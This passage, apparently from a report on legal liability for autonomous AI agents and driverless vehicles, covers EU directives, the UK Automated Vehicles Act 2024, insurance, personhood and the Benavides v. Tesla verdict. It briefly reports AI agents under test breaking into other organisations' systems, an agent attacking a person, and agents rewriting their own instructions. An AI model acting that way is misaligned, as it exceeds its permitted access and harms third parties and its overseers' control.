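A firm may not argue that "the agent did this by itself", but it may argue that "we could not have foreseen that the agent would do this". These arguments can be very similar, and a firm whose agent rewrites its own instructions will want to make both. A sensible way to separate them is to look at what the firm knew about the agent's freedom. If it gave the agent permission to edit its instructions, it should have expected edits. It would then have to show that the kind of harm was unforeseeable, even for a firm that had given this permission.

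AB 316 probably matters most where a defendant would otherwise argue that the machine's autonomous action broke the causal chain between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Courts sometimes accept this argument when another person intervenes, for instance by deliberately misusing a product, but AB 316 prevents defendants from making it about a machine.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

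The new product directive leaves fault claims to national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved. Under its central rule, a claimant would have had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, and that the output had caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did, though the defendant could have rebutted this presumption.

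This would have suited the recruitment case much better than the product directive does. Suppose the firm had a legal duty to check the agent's changes for accuracy but tested only their speed. The applicant would have had to show that this omission probably affected the report, but not exactly how. She could also have claimed for any losses her national fault law covers, possibly including purely financial ones.

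The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Covington reported that a 2024 study for the European Parliament had suggested replacing it with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state.

The argument revived in October 2026, after software agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate that divided the parties supporting the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

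On the other side, Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, said that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, parts of which are not yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, takes a similar view of autonomous agents. In that interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, names Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law. Voss is also centre-right, so the division does not simply follow party lines.

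Kokalari has a good argument against more safety rules, but it does not deal with compensation. Authorities can fine a company under the AI Act, but the fine does not go to the person the company harmed. Van Sparrentak's comparison also has a weakness, because the new product directive covers exploding chargers and would also cover an AI system that physically injured somebody.

Her point about testing is stronger. The Directive compensates only people, so it would not compensate Hugging Face, a company, for the break-in by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI could also argue that an agent under test is not yet on the market. Hugging Face would have to rely on ordinary fault law or a contract. More experience with the new product rules will not help victims of harm that those rules don't cover, though supporters of waiting can fairly say that nobody has yet tried the rules in court and that the Commission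 must review them by December 2030.

### Strict liability without a defect

A 2020 recommendation by the European Parliament went further than either directive. It would have made whoever operates a high-risk AI system liable for the harm it causes, even if nobody was careless and the system had no defect. It would also have capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million and required operators to carry insurance. The Commission chose the weaker fault-based proposal instead.

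The economic case for strict liability is that it gives even careful makers a reason to remove or improve features that cause more harm than they earn. Suppose, using invented figures, that route learning earns a robot's maker €8 per robot each year but causes injuries costing an average of €12, even with every reasonable precaution. Under fault rules, a careful maker pays none of the €12 and keeps the feature, while injured people bear the loss. A strictly liable maker would lose €4 per robot each year, so it would remove the feature or find a safer version. This matters especially for machines that modify themselves, because much of the harm they cause may be impossible to trace to a careless act.

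The main objection to strict liability is that it can also remove features worth having. If the learning is worth €20 a year to the maker and its customers together, but the maker can capture only €8 of that in the price, strict liability leads the maker to drop a feature that does more good than harm. Making the maker liable for every accident may also give owners less reason to take care. These objections are weaker when the victim is a stranger like the neighbour, who got no benefit from the learning and could do little to protect herself.

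### Compulsory insurance

Liability does little for an injured person if whoever is liable has no money. The operator of a single software agent might be a private individual, and a start-up might close before a claim reaches court. Compulsory insurance would ensure that somebody could pay. Insurers might also charge less for agents that have an update gate and keep good records, which would give operators a reason to take these precautions before anyone is hurt.

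But insurers need to estimate risk, usually from past claims, and the past claims of a system that rewrites itself may say little about the version now running. Shared software creates a second difficulty. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 robots, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a €50,000 claim in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims, costing €500,000, and will very rarely face more than 20. If a bad update makes all the robots dangerous at once, and the chance of such an update is also 1 in 1,000, the average cost is still €500,000 a year. But in the year it happens, the insurer owes

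10,000 × €50,000 = €500 million

Selling more policies on the same robot would not spread this risk. The insurer would have to hold much more capital, exclude such events or refuse cover. A law that required insurance nobody would sell would amount to a ban. A limit on each payout or a shared compensation fund could reduce the problem, but victims or the fund's contributors would then bear part of the cost. Article 8 of the product directive allows, but does not require, states to set up compensation schemes for people who can't recover damages from anyone.

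### Legal personhood

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The idea has a precedent in company law, which treats companies as persons that can own property and pay damages. It could help where many people contributed to a machine's behaviour and nobody can tell whose contribution caused the harm. The victim could sue the machine alone, without having to work out who had made each change.

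The objection to electronic personhood is that a machine has only the money people give it. If its owner put €1,000 into its account, the neighbour could win her case against the robot and recover only €1,000 for a broken hip, while the company that sold the robot kept its profits. More than 150 experts opposed the 2017 proposal in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission did not take the proposal up. Lawmakers could require each electronic person to hold enough money or insurance, but they could protect the victim equally well by requiring the same of the owner, without creating a new kind of legal person.

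Personhood would not have helped Shambaugh much either, because he knew from the start which agent had attacked him. A register linking each agent to an insured operator would have given him somebody to sue.

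## Who answers for a driverless vehicle

Road vehicles already have a register of this kind. A number plate leads to a named keeper, and most countries require insurance, so someone hit by a driverless taxi can usually find a company to sue. But traffic law places many duties on the driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no human driver.

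A human driver has to obey signals, drive with care, stop when police say so, deal with a breakdown or collision, and stay sober. A driver who fails to do so can face a fine, a prosecution or a claim for damages. If nobody is driving, the duty to stay sober is no longer needed, but the other duties must pass to someone else. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, is one of the fullest attempts to reassign them.

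| Duty of a human driver | Who takes it over in a driverless taxi under the British rules |
|---|---|
| Drive carefully and obey signs and signals | The company authorised for that vehicle |
| Stop when police direct | The authorised company, since police may signal to the vehicle's equipment, and ignoring them counts as a traffic infraction |
| Notice a breakdown or collision and respond | The licensed operator |
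| Keep the vehicle roadworthy | The licensed operator |
| Compensate people the vehicle injures | The insurer |
| Stay sober, awake and qualified | Nobody |

### The company behind the driving

The Act uses the term "authorised self-driving entity" for the company that answers for the driving. Before a vehicle may drive itself, the transport secretary must conclude that it can do so safely and legally in stated places and conditions, without a person watching the road in case they need to step in. The company then has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle keeps meeting this test. Because the software can change, this duty applies to whatever version the car is running. The company can't excuse a crash by showing that an earlier version was safe when the government authorised it.

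Anything the vehicle does that would be an offence if a human were driving is a traffic infraction under the Act. Software has no guilty mind, so the Act treats the imagined driver's state of mind as unprovable. This excludes offences that depend on intention, but not careless driving, which courts judge by the standard of the driving.

After an infraction, the transport secretary can order the company to prevent similar infractions, pay a penalty, or make amends to road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance". A single infraction is also enough to justify suspending the vehicle's authorisation, but it doesn't result in a criminal conviction for the company. The company must be of good repute and financially sound, and its name appears in a public register.

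### The person inside

Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey, for example on a motorway. While the car is driving itself, the Act calls the person in the driving seat the user-in-charge, and she commits no offence if the car runs a red light. The immunity covers only the way the car drives, so she still has to be sober and hold a licence.

Her immunity also ends if the car signals her to take over and she hasn't done so by the end of a transition period. The government must set rules designed to ensure that the period is long enough and that the car deals safely with someone who does not respond. The Act does not specify the period in seconds. Response times varied widely in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, so a period that suits a typical driver would make some people legally responsible for a car they do not yet control.

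A passenger in a driverless taxi has no duty to take over. On journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives maintenance and breakdowns as examples of the operator's work. Anyone who sends out a vehicle with neither a driver nor a licensed operator commits a crime, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills somebody.

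### Candour and investigation

Companies face the harshest penalties for breaching their duty to be honest with the regulator, often called the duty of candour. A company commits an offence if it gives the government misleading safety information or withholds any it has to provide. Information counts as safety information if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. It rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

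A company can't go to prison, but the regulations may require it to nominate a person responsible for its information. If the company commits an offence involving that information, that person is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consented to the offence is guilty too. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the operator in the car.

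The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find the cause and reduce future risk. They can require anyone to give evidence and can search premises, normally with a warrant. Their reports can include facts from which a reader could infer blame, but can't give an opinion on who is to blame. This should make engineers more willing to talk, but how much more depends on whether courts can use the reports as evidence, which later regulations may settle.

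### What is in force

Most of this scheme, including the immunity, is not yet in operation. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) put a draft of the statement out for consultation in June. The law firm CMS reports that the consultation closed on 9 September and that full implementation should follow in the second half of 2027.

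One part already applies, and since May 2026 it has let companies apply for a government permit to carry passengers in driverless vehicles. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, found in September that this route was unused. Uber and Wayve had just opened London's first robotaxi service under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026) shows the driver with his hands ready to intervene.

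In London, a driverless permit also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the authority should have the licensing power itself, as it does for taxis. The committee doubts that safety figures from American cities will apply to London's more complex roads.

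### Germany, California and the United Nations

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. Its law requires a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If a parked lorry blocks the lane, for instance, the vehicle may propose crossing a solid line, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the road constantly. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company running the service, must make sure someone does this job. The keeper is also liable for injuries, even without proof of fault, and must be insured.

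A remote supervisor can make sensible decisions in situations the designers did not foresee. But someone deciding from a camera picture may take the blame when the question was badly designed, as could have happened to the remote assistant whose wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus. A supervisor also can't help when the vehicle doesn't detect a problem, because it won't send a request.

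California has closed the gap that the San Bruno police found. Since 1 July 2026, an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer of a driverless vehicle that breaks a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must send it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice itself carries no fine, so a company may pay less for an illegal U-turn than a human driver would. But it gives the department a record of the violation, and the department can restrict the company's permit. A large company would hardly notice a traffic fine, but losing access to freeways, as Waymo did in November, costs it business.

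The United Nations rules adopted in June deal with how manufacturers manage safety. A manufacturer must have a safety management system, a structured safety case and evidence that its test methods are sound. It must also monitor the driving system in service and report on its performance. The general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A week before the vote, the Department for Transport expected the rules to come into force in early 2027.

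In-service monitoring is the most useful of these requirements for a system that its maker keeps updating, because approval tests cover only the version the authority examined. The UN rules don't specify who pays an injured person or who faces prosecution, so a country that adopts them still needs laws like Britain's or Germany's.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

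Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this defence had worked in an earlier case, where the driver had been drinking and was himself suing Tesla. In McGee's case, the victims were bystanders. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reports that Judge Beth Bloom did not think McGee's carelessness automatically made him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She let the claim about inadequate warnings proceed, partly because owners might struggle to find the risks described in a manual on the car's touchscreen, but dismissed the claim that the car had a manufacturing defect.

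In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. McGee had already settled with them. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

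Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to a legal duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Its case page lists the appeal as pending.

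The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that limit applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

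### Why assistance and driverless operation differ

Tesla could point to a driver whose job was to watch the road. A court can then divide the fault between a driver who stopped watching and a maker whose design encouraged him to stop. Under the British rules, too, a car isn't driving itself if somebody has to monitor the road ready to intervene. That person keeps all of a driver's duties and gets no immunity.

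Nobody in a driverless taxi has agreed to supervise the driving. If defective software had sent such a taxi through the Key Largo intersection, there would have been no driver like McGee to bear 67% of the fault, and the companies behind the taxi would probably have owed the full $129 million in compensation.

The difference gives makers a financial reason to keep a human nominally in charge, even if people are bad at the job. Verdicts like this one weaken that incentive, because the maker must pay when its design makes inattention likely. Tesla told the court that the verdict would "chill innovation" and harm road safety, Fortune (2025) reports. Large awards could delay assistance systems that prevent more crashes than they cause. But that is a stronger argument against the $200 million in punitive damages than against making Tesla pay a third of the compensation. Without that payment, the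 victims would bear losses that the jury found Tesla had helped cause.

### A safer update with a new kind of crash

In an invented case set in 2029, with the British rules fully in force, a fleet of driverless taxis causes ten injury crashes a year. An update cuts this to six, but two of the six involve bicycles towing child trailers, which the old version always recognised. In one of those two crashes, a taxi hits a trailer and the cyclist breaks her leg.

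The insurer owes her compensation first. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes insurers meet civil claims by other road users. She must show that the taxi caused the accident while driving itself, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. The lower total number of crashes is no defence to her claim. She would receive less if she had partly caused the accident, for example by riding through a red light.

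The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever is legally at fault. The software's average safety record may matter here, because the maker can argue that software which prevents more injuries than it causes is not defective. General product liability law governs that dispute, and the cyclist doesn't have to wait for the result.

The authorised company, here also the maker, has to answer to the government. The Act requires the safety principles to aim for both the standard of careful and competent human drivers and better road safety overall. The update meets the second aim, but a careful driver would have seen the trailer. The Department for Transport accepts that expecting no collisions would be unrealistic and proposes to judge vehicles by behaviour, such as how well they perceive hazards. Under that approach, failing to recognise trailers is a weakness regardless of the total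 number of collisions.

Each trailer crash is also an infraction if a human driver would have been guilty of careless driving, and the transport secretary could then suspend the fleet. Suspension would be a poor choice if passengers switched to human drivers who crash more often. It would make more sense to order a correction and, until it is made, vary the authorisation to exclude streets where trailers are common.

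Whether anyone at the company has committed a crime depends mainly on what the company knew and disclosed. If its simulations had revealed the problem and it told the government only that crashes would fall from ten to six, that statement would be true but misleading. The offence could carry the 14-year maximum if the cyclist's injury counted as serious. If careful testing had not revealed the problem, the company would have a defence. Releasing the update may well have been justified in either case, but the government needed to know about the trailers to judge the trade-off or demand restrictions.

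The fleet operator must detect and respond to problems. Two trailer crashes in a year could look like coincidence, so the operator needs to sort crashes by kind as well as count them. If the operator ignores the maker's warning to keep the taxis off certain streets, it may face the penalties. The maker avoids them only if the operator's failure was the sole cause of the infraction.

The taxi's passenger owes nothing for the way it drove, but the owner of a private self-driving car may have to pay for a crash if she refused an update. Suppose she hears about the trailer crashes and keeps the old version, which is safer for people with trailers but more dangerous for everyone else. If her car then has a crash that the update would have prevented, the insurer must still pay an injured stranger. But under the 2018 law, the policy may let the insurer recover the money from her if she should have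 known that the update was critical for safety.

### Faults that belong to a supplier

The trailer problem might have come from a camera program that the authorised company bought from a supplier. The government would penalise the company, and the insurer would pay the cyclist. The public might never hear the supplier's name, and the supplier could go on selling the same program to other fleets. This is the main objection to making one company answer for everything a vehicle does.

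The usual reply is that the company can recover its losses from the supplier under their contract or in court. The company knows which parts it bought and can test them, and the cyclist can't, so it makes sense for the company to pursue the supplier. The prospect of such claims also gives the supplier a reason to take care.

This deals with the money better than with the safety problem. The contract may limit what the supplier pays, and if the two firms settle in private, other fleets get no warning. Some respondents to the Department for Transport's earlier call for evidence wanted the safety principles to cover the supply chain, but the department thought other parts of the framework could deal with many such issues better.

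The incident inspectors are probably the best of those other parts. The transport secretary can send notices demanding information only to authorised companies and licensed operators, whereas an inspector can require evidence from anyone, including the supplier. An inspector could therefore trace the fault to the camera program and warn every fleet that uses it. But the UK Parliament left the rules on when inspectors must report, and whether they must publish their findings, to later regulations.
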